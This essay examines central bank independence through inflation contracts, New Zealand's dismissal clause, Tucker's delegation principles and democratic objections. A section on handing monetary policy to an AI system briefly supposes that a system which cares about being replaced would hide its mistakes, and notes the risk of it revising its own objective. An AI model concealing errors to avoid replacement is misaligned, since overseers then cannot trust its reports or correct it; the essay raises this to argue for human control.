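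In the example, suppose that the banker's weight is 0.2 and people expect inflation of 0.8 percent. (The possibility of an override would raise this expectation a little, which the arithmetic ignores.) Overriding the banker adds 3 units to the government's loss, perhaps through embarrassment or a fall in the currency. After a shock of −4, the government would like more inflation than the banker allows, but the extra inflation would reduce its loss by only 1.61, less than the 3 units an override adds, so it does nothing. After a shock of −12, the reduction would be 5.88, so it overrides the banker.

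The banker can foresee an override too, and would rather give some ground than lose control. Without that threat, the banker would set inflation at 2.8 percent and output would fall 10 percent below normal. Raising inflation to 3.6 percent limits the fall in output to 9.2 percent, which is just enough to make an override not worthwhile, so the government never has to use its power. The banker behaves as a conservative in ordinary years and moves towards what the government wants in very bad ones.

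New Zealand's 1989 law let a minister tell the central bank to pursue something other than price stability, but only in public, and the instruction lapsed after twelve months unless the minister renewed it. Donald Brash, the governor at the time, explained in *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand* why a minister worried about re-election would hesitate to do this. He expected financial markets to react badly, and he could not see how the resulting rise in interest rates and fall in the exchange rate would win votes.

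### New Zealand's dismissal clause

New Zealand came closer than any other country to using an inflation contract, and many people believed it had done so. In *Interview with Donald Brash* (Levy, 1999), the governor recalled hearing from a French school about a national exam question whose author evidently thought Brash's salary fell when inflation rose. The system's designers had considered tying the governor's pay to inflation and found the idea attractive in theory. They rejected it because unemployment tends to rise while a central bank is bringing inflation down from a high level, so the governor would have earned more as other people lost their jobs.

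Walsh also foresaw that it would be difficult to make a banker's pay very sensitive to results, and that the right penalty might depend on circumstances in complicated ways. Two economists claimed that his penalty was no longer the best if the government cared how much it paid the banker. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, replied that this result came from neglecting the requirement that the pay be good enough for someone to accept the job.

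These disputes have mattered little in practice, because governments have not adopted the contracts. *Central Bank Independence and the 'Free Lunch Puzzle'* (al-Nowaihi, Levine and Mandilaras, 2006) treats New Zealand as the only exception and concludes that the theory is more useful for recommending institutions than for describing them.

The idea of performance pay returned in Britain after inflation overshot its target. Bholat's *Time to pay policy-makers based on their performance* called for reform of central bankers' pay. City A.M.'s *Bank of England monetary bosses should have their pay tied to inflation* made a similar case but conceded that the threat of losing some pay would not by itself improve policy. The hope was that officials who shared the pain would have more authority when they asked workers to accept lower real wages. Walsh, by contrast, proposed a penalty because it would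 change the interest rate the banker chose.

New Zealand relied on the threat of dismissal instead. The government could remove the governor for inadequate performance under an agreement with the finance minister. The agreement set a target of 0 to 2 percent inflation and allowed exceptions for events such as changes in sales taxes, natural disasters and outbreaks of livestock disease.

Walsh showed that, in theory, firing the banker whenever inflation passes some critical level can work as well as the ideal pay contract. The threat is believable because the government can find another banker. In *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (Walsh, 1995), he argued that New Zealand's law had essentially the right structure, since the critical level has to allow for supply shocks and errors in measuring inflation. He saw a weakness in the government's power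 to renegotiate the target, which gave it an incentive to set the critical level too high.

Inflation reached 2.2 percent in the year to June 1995, above the target range. According to Levy's interview, the minister wrote a public letter asking the bank's non-executive directors whether the governor's performance had been adequate, and their reply was also public. As well as comparing inflation with the target, the directors examined how the governor had made his decisions and whether he had stayed committed to price stability. Inflation was still above the range at the end of 1996, at 2.4 percent, but Brash kept his job. The range later became 0 to 3 percent, which fits Walsh's worry about renegotiation but doesn't prove him right.

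*Accountability in Practice* (Walsh, 1996) describes how New Zealand's central bank began to emphasise its own estimate of "underlying" inflation when consumer price inflation rose above the target range in late 1994. The bank had a good reason, because the consumer price index included interest costs, so raising interest rates to fight inflation pushed the index up at first. But the bank was now constructing the statistic by which the directors judged its governor. Walsh thought the bank had kept its credibility only because it had already delivered several years of low inflation.

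He also noticed that inflation today reflects policy from a year or more ago, so a breach is weak evidence of whether current policy is right. One remedy is to judge the bank on its forecasts. In *Inflation Forecast Contracts*, Gersbach and Hahn (2012) studied paying central bankers for forecasting inflation accurately. They found that this improved the forecasts and had some adverse effect on output, but raised welfare on balance. A forecaster who also controls the interest rate can be accurate either by predicting well or by steering inflation to the forecast after circumstances have changed.

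### Who holds the government to the contract?

Contracts, targets and dismissal clauses all assume that the government will carry them out, so McCallum's point that the government has a commitment problem as well as the bank applies to all three. He wrote in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that contracts do not overcome the motive for breaking promises but "merely relocate it".

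Suppose that people believe in the penalty of 2 and agree wages on the basis of zero inflation. The government would still like some surprise inflation, and it can tell the banker, formally or privately, that it will not collect the penalty this year. The banker, who shares society's preferences, then chooses the inflation that the government wants. People who foresee this will not believe in the penalty, and inflation returns to 2 percent.

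al-Nowaihi and colleagues agree that there will be times when everyone concerned would rather renegotiate than enforce the contract, and that this destroys its credibility unless something else holds it in place. Walsh had an answer to the question of why a government that cannot commit to low inflation could commit to a contract. It is harder to change an institution than a policy. A government can cut interest rates quietly on any day of the year, but to change a central bank's statute it must announce the change, find the votes and perhaps assemble a supermajority.

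That answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the legislature's procedures more than on the contract. The size of the penalty matters only if those procedures make the penalty hard to waive. McCallum is right that a contract does not create commitment by itself, but he would be wrong to conclude that the location of the problem makes no difference, since some promises are harder to break than others.

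### Choosing the goals of an AI system

Writing an objective for an AI system that designs economic policy is much like appointing a conservative central banker. In both cases, the principal decides how much weight the agent should give inflation relative to output, then leaves the agent to act. But a legislature has to choose from the available candidates, each with a full set of opinions, whereas an AI system's designers can change one part of its objective without changing the rest.

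Rogoff's trade-off arises because the government can choose only the banker's weight on output. A conservative banker has a low weight, which reduces both the inflation bias and the response to shocks. Designers of an AI system could instead keep society's weight of 0.5 and set k to zero, so that the system aims for normal output rather than 4 percent above it. The system would then choose the same policy as a banker with Walsh's contract, and society's loss would be 6.67. Nobody would need to pay the system, and the government would not have to announce a target that it expected the system to miss.

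The advantage depends on the system having the objective its designers intended. A system that learns from examples or rewards may end up with somewhat different priorities, which nobody can observe directly. Beetsma and Jensen studied the same problem with human bankers in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*. They found that when the government is unsure of the banker's preferences, the best inflation contract does better than the best target, and a combination of the two does best. One possible explanation is that a target works through the banker's own dislike of missing it, which may be stronger or weaker than expected, while a contract imposes an external penalty of known size.

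That outside penalty has no obvious equivalent for an AI system, because a pay contract assumes an agent that wants pay. Developers often train systems with numerical rewards, but these rewards change how the system behaves and usually end when training does. Although a training reward can look like a wage, it is therefore closer to Rogoff's appointment than to Walsh's contract. The threat of dismissal has the same limitation. An AI system might be easier to replace than a governor, but the threat would influence only a system that cared about being replaced, and such a system would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

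The government could write the contract with the company that runs the system instead, since companies do want money. But Walsh's contract depends on the banker sharing the government's concern for inflation and unemployment, so that the penalty only has to correct a bias. A company that cared only about its fee, and lost money for each point of inflation, would want to push inflation as low as possible, even below zero. So the contract would have to include everything the government cares about, with the right weights.

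Lawyers and economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some circumstances out, as nearly all contracts do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, have argued that the reward given to an AI system is incomplete in the same way. In one of their examples, a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it, because he understands what the employer would want and what a court or a neighbour would think. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over. The inflation contract can be so simple largely because it relies on the same kind of understanding. It doesn't need to tell the governor not to ruin the country's banks in order to hit the target.

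Some economists would also question whether the designers should focus on the inflation bias. *Institutions for Monetary Stability* noted that Rogoff, Lohmann, Walsh, and Persson and Tabellini all presume that this bias is the central problem, and argued that monetary policy has failed more often because policymakers, politicians and economists misunderstood the economy. It therefore favoured a highly independent bank with discretion over its goals as well as its methods. The equivalent for an AI system would be permission to revise its own objective as it learned more. But Walsh's argument about bankers choosing their own goals applies here. A system that started out slightly more averse to inflation than society might, by its own standards, be right to make its successor much more so. It would be safer for the system to propose changes and for the legislature to decide on them.

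Whoever can make those changes can also break the promise. Suppose the system aims for normal output, and the government can retrain it after firms and workers have agreed wages. The government could then raise inflation and output by 1.33 points each, and reduce the year's loss by 1.33, by giving the system the government's own objective. The gain is the same whatever shock has occurred, because the system was already responding to shocks correctly. If the drawbacks of retraining for the government are smaller than this gain, people will expect retraining, and the inflation bias will return in full. A government must usually go through a public and contested process to replace a governor, but changing a number in an objective might take an afternoon, and outsiders might not find out.

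The obstacles that Walsh relied on would therefore have to be created deliberately, for instance by requiring the government to publish any change to the objective and to wait before it takes effect. If the delay were longer than most wage agreements, people would know the new objective by the time they next agreed wages, and the government would gain nothing from surprise. The same delay would be dangerous if the system had a serious fault. An emergency power to switch it off would solve that problem, but if ministers could set the interest rate while the system was off, they could create surprise inflation simply by declaring an emergency.

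## The view that delegation is legitimate only under strict conditions

Rogoff and Walsh judged delegation by its results, so in their view a legislature should create an independent bank if doing so lowers inflation with little loss of jobs. Paul Tucker, who helped to design the Bank of England's powers after the 2008 financial crisis, thinks that good results alone cannot justify giving power to people whom voters cannot remove. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he sets conditions that a legislature should meet before delegating, drawn from democracy, the rule of law and the separation of powers as well as from economics.

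### Why good results are not enough

Economists usually imagine a well-meaning planner and ask whether delegation would help the planner keep a promise, while constitutional theorists start from the danger that whoever holds power will abuse it. Tucker thinks central banks need a justification that addresses both concerns.

He also expects every part of government to fail badly at some point. Voters can replace ministers who fail without losing faith in the system, but they cannot vote out a central banker, so their anger may turn against the system itself. If people accept a central bank only because it performs well, they have no reason to accept it after it fails badly.

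In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that expertise alone does not justify independence, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a minister. For about five years before 1997, the Bank of England published its advice on interest rates and its view of the economy, and the Treasury set the rates.

Credible commitment is a better reason to delegate, but Tucker thinks that on its own it would justify giving nearly everything to independent agencies, because governments struggle to keep promises in almost every field.

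Tucker adds a constitutional argument that does not depend on any theory of inflation. English parliaments won the right to approve taxes, but a government that can create money can get round that right by inflating away its debts instead of asking for more tax. Tucker concludes that the executive (the president, or the prime minister and cabinet) is the last body that should hold this power. The legislature could run monetary policy through a committee or tie the currency to gold, but he doubts that modern voters would tolerate the swings in output and jobs that came with gold. That leaves an independent bank, which the legislature creates and can abolish. By the same reasoning, letting the finance ministry retrain an AI system that sets monetary policy would return the power to the executive.

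### Simple agents and trustees

A simple agent does what the government currently wants, and a minister can reverse its decisions. A trustee receives a purpose and the powers to pursue it, and must keep to that purpose even when the government would prefer something else.

Tucker sorts American agencies by how much influence elected politicians have over them. When he wrote, the president could dismiss the head of the Environmental Protection Agency at will. The president could not dismiss the commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, this way, but Congress voted on the SEC's budget every year. The Fed's governors had job security and the Fed had its own income, so Tucker counts it as a trustee.

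Vague mandates are much more dangerous when an agency is a trustee. The SEC must protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help firms raise capital, but its statute does not explain how to balance these aims. President Trump's first administration appointed a chair who planned to put more emphasis on raising capital. Tucker finds this reasonable because elected officials should make the choices between public goals. If the SEC were a trustee, its commissioners would make that choice and nobody could correct them.

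A trustee answers to the legislature for how it uses its powers, and legislators answer to voters for creating and keeping the arrangement. Neither kind of accountability works if legislators do not understand what they have delegated.

An AI system whose decisions a minister could reverse would legally be a simple agent. But the power to reverse a decision protects voters only if the minister can tell when the decision is wrong. If the system knows far more and reasons far better than the people overseeing it, the minister may accept whatever it decides. The system would then act as a trustee without the precise mandate that a trustee needs.

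### The Principles for Delegation

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a post on a finance blog, reproduces Tucker's principles in full. The Delegation Criteria help a legislature decide whether to insulate an agency at all. It should do so only after wide public debate, and only if all seven criteria hold:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
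3. Government has a problem committing credibly to a settled policy.
4. There are good grounds for confidence that the policy instruments will work, and a community of relevant experts exists outside the agency.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power.
6. The legislature has committees able to oversee how the agency does its job and, separately, whether the whole arrangement is working.
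7. Society can give the agency's policymakers enough esteem or prestige to help bind them to the goal.

The five Design Precepts concern how to delegate:

1. Purposes and powers: legislators state the agency's purpose, objectives, powers and limits. They and the public must be able to understand the objective and monitor whether the agency is meeting it.
2. Procedures: the law states who will use the powers and how. Decisions belong to a committee whose members have one vote each and serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician can appoint a committee of allies.
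3. Operating principles: the agency publishes how it plans to use its discretion.
4. Transparency and accountability: the agency discloses enough for elected representatives to judge both its conduct and the design of the arrangement.
5. Emergencies: the law sets out what happens if a disaster takes the agency to the limits of its powers, and how democratic accountability works then.

If an agency has several objectives, the legislature must rank them strictly, as British law does, so that the agency pursues a lower one only as far as the higher one allows. An agency with several missions needs a separate committee for each, and most members should sit on only one. Tucker expects that officials would otherwise concentrate on whichever mission attracts the most attention, as he thinks the Fed did under Alan Greenspan, its chairman from 1987 to 2006.

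To protect individuals, an independent agency should also not create criminal laws or impose ruinous fines, and its rules should restrict people's freedom no more than its purpose requires. Elected politicians may keep the power to override the agency if the statute states that power openly and they use it in public, as New Zealand's 1989 law required.

Tucker doubts that judges could take the place of these arrangements. A court can decide whether an agency has exceeded its powers or treated someone unfairly, but it cannot supply public consent to the agency's aims. Judges develop principles case by case without consulting the public, and few people would want legislators to make judges explain themselves. Tucker's example is American antitrust law. Several decades ago, judges switched from the Harvard school's doctrine to the Chicago school's, which is more tolerant of large firms. No elected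 legislator had decided on this change, which had major effects on the economy.

He would still have judges review agencies, lightly if an agency meets his principles and no basic rights are involved, and more closely otherwise. A court could also check whether an AI system had stayed within its mandate, but that would not show that the mandate was good or that voters had agreed to it.

### Two looser standards

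Majone (1996), in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, made the European case for what he called non-majoritarian institutions, which hold public power without answering directly to voters or their representatives. Elected governments can undo their predecessors' policies, so he thought a democracy could make its long-term promises more credible by entrusting them to such a body.

Majone argued that independent bodies may pursue policies that can leave everyone better off, but that policies that take from some people to give to others need a majority's approval. He thought independent bodies raised fairly minor problems of legitimacy, because their tasks were narrow and their independence was limited.

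Few policies fall clearly on one side of Majone's line. A rule that makes banks safer protects everyone from a crisis, but it may also make mortgages harder for poorer households to get. Tucker has the same difficulty and admits that politics and administration cannot be cleanly divided. He argues that the public must therefore debate what counts as political before the legislature delegates anything. In *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, the transcript of a Mercatus Center podcast interview, he adds that Europe has gone from almost no independent agencies before the mid-1980s to too many.

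The euro crisis raised another problem for theories based on commitment. Genschel and Tesche (2020), in *Supranational agents as de-commitment devices*, argue that independent European institutions can also release governments from commitments that have become outdated and harmful. On their account, the ECB did not save the euro in 2012 by enforcing the bans on financing governments and bailing them out. Tucker, in *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap* (2020), sees a conflict between the case for giving the ECB an especially tight mandate and the ECB's role as the euro area's emergency economic actor. An AI system that always kept to its mandate would be good at commitment, but in the ECB's place it might have let the euro collapse.

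The political theorist Jens van 't Klooster objects to fixed limits on what governments may delegate. In 1964, the economist Paul Samuelson told Congress that there could be no place in American life for a central bank answerable only to itself. In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), van 't Klooster takes him to mean that elected governments must always be able to reverse the decisions of unelected experts. Many critics of independence agree. Van 't Klooster replies that there are too few elected officials to make every political choice, and that they sometimes rightly prefer to rely on people with more knowledge and time. His main objection is that Samuelson's principle would itself limit democracy, because voters and their representatives could no longer choose an independent bank.

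He therefore thinks a government may delegate political choices, by which he means moral choices on important and contested issues, if it can justify doing so to citizens. It must weigh two things:

- Economic sovereignty, meaning its power to achieve its own economic aims. Which policies would it lose, and which of those would it have wanted to use?
- The quality of policy. What would good policy look like, and why would the delegate be better at it? Openness and accountability count here, as well as results.

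The government's reasons for delegating must also rest on plausible facts and reasonable moral beliefs. Some critics suspect that independence exists to serve the financial industry's interest in low inflation, a motive that could not justify it.

Tucker and van 't Klooster disagree about whether a legislature may delegate a major choice about who gains and who loses. Tucker's fifth criterion forbids it, however large the benefits. Van 't Klooster does not rule it out in advance, so an AI policy designer would be easier to justify under his standard. But that standard also requires governments to keep renewing the justification as the delegate gains new tools and goals. He thinks this is why the standard defence of the ECB no longer held after 2008.

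### Interest rates, bond purchases and bank supervision

Interest-rate decisions come close to meeting Tucker's conditions. Central banks' supervision of commercial banks fits them less well, as does quantitative easing, which means large purchases of bonds and other assets like those the Fed made after 2008.

| Test | Interest rates | Quantitative easing | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Inflation target, with new figures every month | Same target | Often just "safety and soundness", with no number |
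| Commitment problem | Strong, because cuts win votes before inflation rises | Disputed when inflation is too low | Strong, because easy credit is popular |
| Instruments that work | Broadly, though with long delays | Effects less certain | Extra capital makes banks safer, but its effect on lending is uncertain |
| No large distributive choices | Effects have no clear pattern | Raises asset prices; buying company bonds favours some firms | Limits on mortgages affect particular borrowers |
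| Effective oversight | Legislators can compare inflation with the target | Possible, but purchases are harder to judge | Very difficult before a bank fails, because the evidence is confidential |

The commitment test is the most disputed one for quantitative easing. Lawrence Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the case for independence loses its force when the main problem is too little inflation, and that monetary policy had moved closer to matters that democracies leave to elected politicians. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide enough stimulus after 2008, because low interest rates were unpopular with savers, many of whom vote, and investors would have suspected a government of planning to inflate away its debts. Van 't Klooster is less sure that it mattered who was in charge during the worst of the crisis, because governments might have made similar choices.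 He is concerned about the more targeted tools that central banks adopted later.

By December 2018, the ECB had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds, mostly public ones. Such purchases, known as quantitative easing, raise the prices of financial assets, most of which belong to the richest 5 percent of households. Tucker distinguishes distributive effects from distributive choices. He accepts that quantitative easing probably made the rich richer, but doubts that any central banker voted for it to help them.

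This distinction is more convincing for the first round of purchases than for later ones. Once a central bank knows who gains from its purchases, it chooses that outcome along with lower interest rates, even if it would have preferred another way of lowering them. Tucker partly accepts this point when he writes that the legislature should build any major distributive effects into the delegation from the start.

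Buying company bonds is harder to defend. Van 't Klooster reports that the ECB's programme bought bonds issued by oil and gas companies in Spain and Italy, German car makers and the airline Ryanair, but none from sustainable energy companies. Tucker proposes buying bonds from as many sectors as possible and choosing them by a formula. This would stop officials from favouring particular firms, but whoever writes the formula would still decide which firms qualify, and an AI system following it would distribute credit on their behalf.

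Bank supervision has a different weakness. Supervisors usually cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, and their legal objectives are often vague, so legislators learn whether supervision worked only when a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. He proposes that elected politicians decide how severe a shock the banking system must be able to withstand. According to Money and Banking, he also suggests a limit on how often society should expect a crisis like that of 2008. Regular stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe recession, would then give legislators results to examine.

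Tucker also distinguishes between uses of the same tool. Requiring banks to hold more capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) makes them less likely to fail. Some European officials also want to raise and lower the requirement to smooth out booms in lending. Tucker objects that nobody would know whether this had worked. An AI system that predicted the effects better might meet this objection, but outside experts would still need to be able to check its predictions.

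### Does any real central bank meet the conditions?

By Tucker's own account, perhaps no central bank meets these conditions. He gives the American system a "half-pass" for how it sets its goal, because the Fed chose its own target and discussed it with members of Congress only in private. Britain does better, because the Treasury sets the target. But the Bank of England does not use a formal committee to decide whether to lend to banks in trouble, which Tucker, who helped to run the system, calls a weakness.

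He replies that the principles are a standard for reform. If an independent agency could meet them under a better law, it has a "remediable legitimacy problem", and the legislature should fix the law. If its task could never meet them, the task should return to politicians. If politicians control a task that could meet the principles, society may be missing the benefits of delegation.

Tucker found nothing in American constitutional law that would prevent Congress from following his principles, but he doubts that it will. Members of Congress save time and avoid blame by writing vague mandates, and courts are reluctant to intervene. He concludes that each generation of Fed leaders must make sure the Fed uses its powers in keeping with the country's values.

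Tucker's reply keeps the principles useful as a standard but weakens them as strict conditions, because almost any agency could meet them under a sufficiently different law. If Congress never passes that law, the public has to rely on the restraint of unelected officials, which the conditions were supposed to make less necessary. Tucker writes in *Monetary Independence and the Separation of Powers* that the Bank of England showed such restraint after the crisis, when it asked the government not to give it certain powers and largely succeeded. He has not seen the same attitude at the Fed.

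This weakness matters more for a new delegate than an old one. Abolishing the Fed's independence because its mandate is vague could do serious harm, so there is a case for tolerating the fault while trying to correct it. That case doesn't apply to an AI system that has no power yet, because the legislature can insist that all the conditions hold before it delegates anything.

### Questions for any delegate

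Some of Tucker's conditions assume that the delegate is a group of people. He wants a committee to vote partly because this spreads power and reveals disagreement. An AI system would need another way to show how uncertain its decisions are. He wants more than one politician to control appointments, and the equivalent for an AI system is control over changes to its objective. He relies on officials' desire for esteem to keep them to their mandate, and a machine may have no such desire. The following questions cover the same ground, along with van 't Klooster's, for human and machine delegates:

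1. Can the legislature state the goal clearly, and is the public likely to go on supporting it?
2. Would elected politicians struggle to keep this promise themselves, and is the delegate more likely to keep it?
3. Do the delegate's tools work, and can independent experts check?
4. Who gains and who loses, and has the legislature already made that choice?
5. What would the elected government no longer be able to do, and is the improvement in policy worth it?
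6. What keeps the delegate to its goal when nobody can give it orders?
7. Can legislators explain the goal to voters, and can outsiders see whether the delegate is meeting it?
8. Who can change the delegate or its objective, and does more than one elected body have to agree in public?
9. Does the delegate publish how it will use its discretion, along with the data that others need to judge its decisions?
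10. If an emergency takes the delegate to the limits of its powers, who decides what happens next?
11. Can the legislature take the power back?

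## The democratic objection to independent central banks

Tucker thinks a legislature may give power to unelected officials under strict conditions. Other writers think that no central bank could meet such conditions, or that meeting them would not be enough. If they are right, the example of independent central banks is a reason to be wary of further delegation.

### The trade-off between inflation and jobs

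The economist Joseph Stiglitz objects that central bankers make political choices. A bank that raises interest rates because it fears inflation accepts a greater risk of unemployment. Economists can estimate both risks, but their models cannot determine how many lost jobs a one-point reduction in inflation is worth. Stiglitz (1998) writes in *Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, "These trade-offs involve values." In a newspaper column, *Too important for bankers*, he allowed that monetary policy might belong above politics if central bankers did nothing but choose the software for clearing payments.

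His argument has three premises:

1. Different monetary policies favour different groups, and no single policy is best for everyone.
2. Choosing between those groups requires a value judgment.
3. In a democracy, value judgments with such large effects belong to people who answer to voters.

It follows that unelected experts should not make these choices on their own.

Defenders of independence usually deny the objection's first premise. In the inflation-bias model, the extra inflation creates no jobs, so a bank that removes it makes everyone better off. The economist Adam Posen, quoted by the legal scholar Annelise Riles in *Financial Citizenship* (2018), said economists presented independence this way, as a means of making society as a whole more patient at nobody's expense. He added that it also sounded like "a right wing coup", and that in many ways it was one.

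This defence is more convincing for average inflation than for the response to a shock. A conservative banker lets a bad shock reduce output by more than society would like, and the people who lose their jobs as a result may not gain from lower inflation. So even in the economists' model, whoever decides how to respond to a shock has to decide whose losses matter more.

Defenders can instead accept all three premises and argue that the legislature has already made the value judgment by choosing the bank's goal. Morris cites the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argues that a bank with a single objective faces far fewer trade-offs, so delegating to it creates no democratic deficit.

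Stiglitz also doubts that any central bank is truly independent. He argues that every public institution answers to somebody, and the only question is to whom. In *A Revolution in Monetary Policy* (Stiglitz 2013), he says that the Fed came to share the outlook of the banks it was supposed to regulate. In the 2008 crisis, the president of the New York Fed had a central role in rescuing banks that had played a part in his appointment. Lawrence Summers, who defends the Fed's independence, accepts part of this criticism. Riles quotes him as calling it "indefensible" that a member of Goldman Sachs's board was then chairing the New York Fed's board as a representative of the public interest. But Summers warns that a regulator needs people who understand finance, and they are likely to come from the industry.

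A weaker part of Stiglitz's case is his observation that China, India and Brazil, whose central banks were less independent, came through the crisis much better than Europe and the United States. These countries differed in many other ways, including India's tradition of regulating its banks, which Stiglitz himself praises.

Stiglitz wants workers, consumers and small merchants to have more say in who runs the central bank and how, but he does not conclude that ministers must set interest rates. His objection would apply to any unelected delegate, however competent, whose task involves choosing between the interests of different groups. Those groups would need a voice in choosing the delegate or deciding what it should value.

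### The mandate as an incomplete contract

Goodhart's reply works only if the legislature can settle the important choices in advance. The economic historian Eric Monnet thinks it cannot. In *The Democratic Challenge of Central Bank Credit Policies*, he compares a central bank to an insurer, since it provides money to banks and governments when nobody else will. The terms of this insurance are an incomplete contract because legislators cannot foresee every crisis, every effect on the distribution of wealth, or every way monetary policy will interact with taxation, energy prices or housing.

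The argument can be put as follows:

1. A mandate gives a central bank democratic authority only for the choices that legislators made when they wrote it.
2. No usable mandate can settle all the important choices a central bank will face.
3. The bank must therefore make some important choices that legislators have not made.

The conclusion is that a mandate, however carefully drafted, cannot make the bank's decisions legitimate by itself.

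Legislators could try to close the gap with a rule so detailed that it leaves the bank no discretion. Monnet observes that they usually do the opposite and write very general laws, while the defence of independence assumes that the bank is following a precise mandate. Under European law, for example, the ECB must support the European Union's general economic policies, including full employment and environmental protection, as long as this does not endanger price stability. The law does not settle whether the ECB should therefore lend at lower rates to banks that finance wind farms. In practice, the ECB has interpreted its own mandate, with occasional review by the courts.

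Tucker would accept that mandates have gaps, but he has to deny that the gaps are large, because his conditions reserve major choices about values for politicians. Monnet's best reply is that nobody can know beforehand how large they are. When European governments wrote the ECB's mandate in the early 1990s, few people expected the bank to hold trillions of euros of government debt or to have to decide whether to buy oil companies' bonds.

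Monnet's remedy is a European Credit Council, which would advise the European Parliament and have no power over the ECB. The Parliament questions the ECB every quarter but has far less economic expertise to draw on. The ECB has more than 400 full-time economists, and the national central banks in the euro area have at least as many again, while the Parliament usually has four reports by outside experts for each session.

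Under Monnet's proposal, the Council would have its own staff, comparable to the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress independent analysis of budgets. It would work out alternative policies, show how each would affect the EU's other aims, and put them before the Parliament. If the Council proposed cheaper central bank loans for insulating homes, the ECB could refuse, but it would have to explain how the loans would conflict with price stability. At present, the ECB's critics have to show that such loans would be compatible with its mandate. A poor explanation could count against the ECB if the matter reached the European Court of Justice.

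Several countries had credit councils after the Second World War. Monnet admits that they were secretive and escaped effective parliamentary control, and that critics in the 1970s and 1980s accused the system of serving vested interests. He also supports central bank independence, because a government that controlled the creation of money could fund popular projects or make credit cheaper before an election. His argument implies that, even if a delegate has a good mandate, someone outside it must have enough expertise to propose alternatives and require a proper answer to them.

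### Explanation without control

Leah Downey, a political theorist, agrees with Monnet about mandates but thinks his remedy misses the main problem. Even if the Parliament and the Council had excellent information and made excellent arguments, the ECB could hear them out and still do what it had planned.

Downey's example is Fed Listens, a programme the Fed began in 2019 as part of its strategy review. Officials toured the country to hear from the public, and the Fed sought advice from academics and its own staff. The Fed did not invite Congress to take part, although only Congress has the power to make it change course.

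Downey calls the usual defence of central banks "guardrails and compliance". The legislature sets limits and later checks whether the bank has kept to them. Her case against it has two premises:

1. In a democracy, the people must be able to steer public policy through their elected representatives.
2. Checking whether a bank has kept to its mandate does not allow representatives to steer what it does within the mandate.

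If both are true, an independent bank can obey its mandate, explain every decision and still be undemocratic.

Downey argues that central bank officials can use their judgment without being autonomous, as long as elected politicians regularly review policy and give them new guidance, an approach she calls iterative governance. Legislators would not set the interest rate at each meeting. She also expects debate to improve if politicians have power over monetary policy, since legislators who cannot change it have little reason to understand it. She cites an account that citizens of ancient Athens talked about politics so much because they had the right to decide.

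Australia provides some support for the view that central bank independence can help elected politicians avoid blame. Morris reports that politicians there stress the Reserve Bank's independence when voters are angry about interest rates, although the government can legally overrule the bank. She also cites Downey's view that the US Congress has let its own power over monetary policy waste away.

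Defenders of central bank independence reject Downey's first premise, or at least her reading of it. They argue that a people can also govern itself by deciding not to control something for a while, much as a person might ask a friend to hold their car keys. Van 't Klooster's reply to Samuelson, that forbidding delegation would itself limit democracy, applies here too.

They can also object that regular guidance might bring back the inflation bias, but that would depend on when the guidance took effect. If it took effect only after the next round of wage agreements, legislators could steer policy but would have little chance to surprise anyone. Downey's proposal is therefore easier to reconcile with the case for commitment than it first appears. The proposal would rule out any delegate that the legislature could judge only afterwards, even one that had never broken its instructions.

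### Can voters take the power back?

The most common defence against these objections is that elected governments chose to make central banks independent and can reverse that choice, so an unelected committee sets interest rates only as long as voters' representatives allow it. Alan Blinder points out that a legislature can usually revoke a central bank's independence by the same process it uses to change any other law.

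Riles notes that Blinder makes an exception for the European Union, where the Maastricht Treaty protects the ECB's independence. Changing the treaty requires the agreement of every member state, so even if majorities in most of them wanted a different arrangement, they could not get it without the others. Some countries also protect their central banks in their constitutions, which are usually harder to amend than ordinary laws, so decisions made decades ago can bind today's voters.

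Morris compares central bank independence with a bill of rights, which also places some decisions beyond the reach of a majority. She thinks such a restriction is easier to justify when it protects people with little power. Critics of central banks argue that independence protects investors and the financial industry, which are already powerful. Defenders can answer that inflation also hurts pensioners on fixed incomes and poor people whose savings are in cash. The strength of the comparison depends on who gains most from low inflation, which varies between countries.

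Even where repeal is easy, it is a crude form of control, because a legislator who objects to one decision would have to vote to abolish the whole arrangement. The defenders' two main arguments also conflict. Independence makes a promise of low inflation believable because governments find independence hard to reverse, as Walsh argued about contracts, but it is more democratic if they can reverse it easily. A legislature that delegates to anyone has to decide how much credibility to give up for democratic control, or the reverse, and the euro area's founders gave up nearly all of the democratic control that easy reversal provides.

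### Why so many countries adopted it

The popularity of independent central banks needs explaining, given how contested the democratic case is. More countries, among them Albania, Sweden, Kazakhstan and New Zealand, made their central banks more independent in the 1990s than in any other decade since the Second World War. The *Financial Times* thought the arguments for independence "appear overwhelming", and *The Economist* considered the debate more or less won. *Bank on Democracy*, a 1999 essay by the political scientists Sheri Berman and Kathleen McNamara, compares independence to a secular Lent, in which governments prove their virtue by giving up control of their economies.

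According to the sociological argument, central bank independence spread largely because of what it signalled to investors. Countries with very different economies adopted it within a few years. On this account, few of them had good evidence that it would work for them, but a government that needed foreign lenders would gain from looking respectable in any case. James Forder, an economist at Oxford, has similarly argued that the evidence was too weak to explain why independence was so widely approved.

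Defenders dispute the claim about evidence, which rests on inflation statistics, but they also have a reply that does not depend on those statistics. If the problem was that nobody believed governments' promises, a central bank that reassured investors was doing part of its job. However, independence may reassure investors only because they have heard that it should, so it could stop working when opinion changes. The reassurance was also aimed at lenders, although voters were the ones who gave up control.

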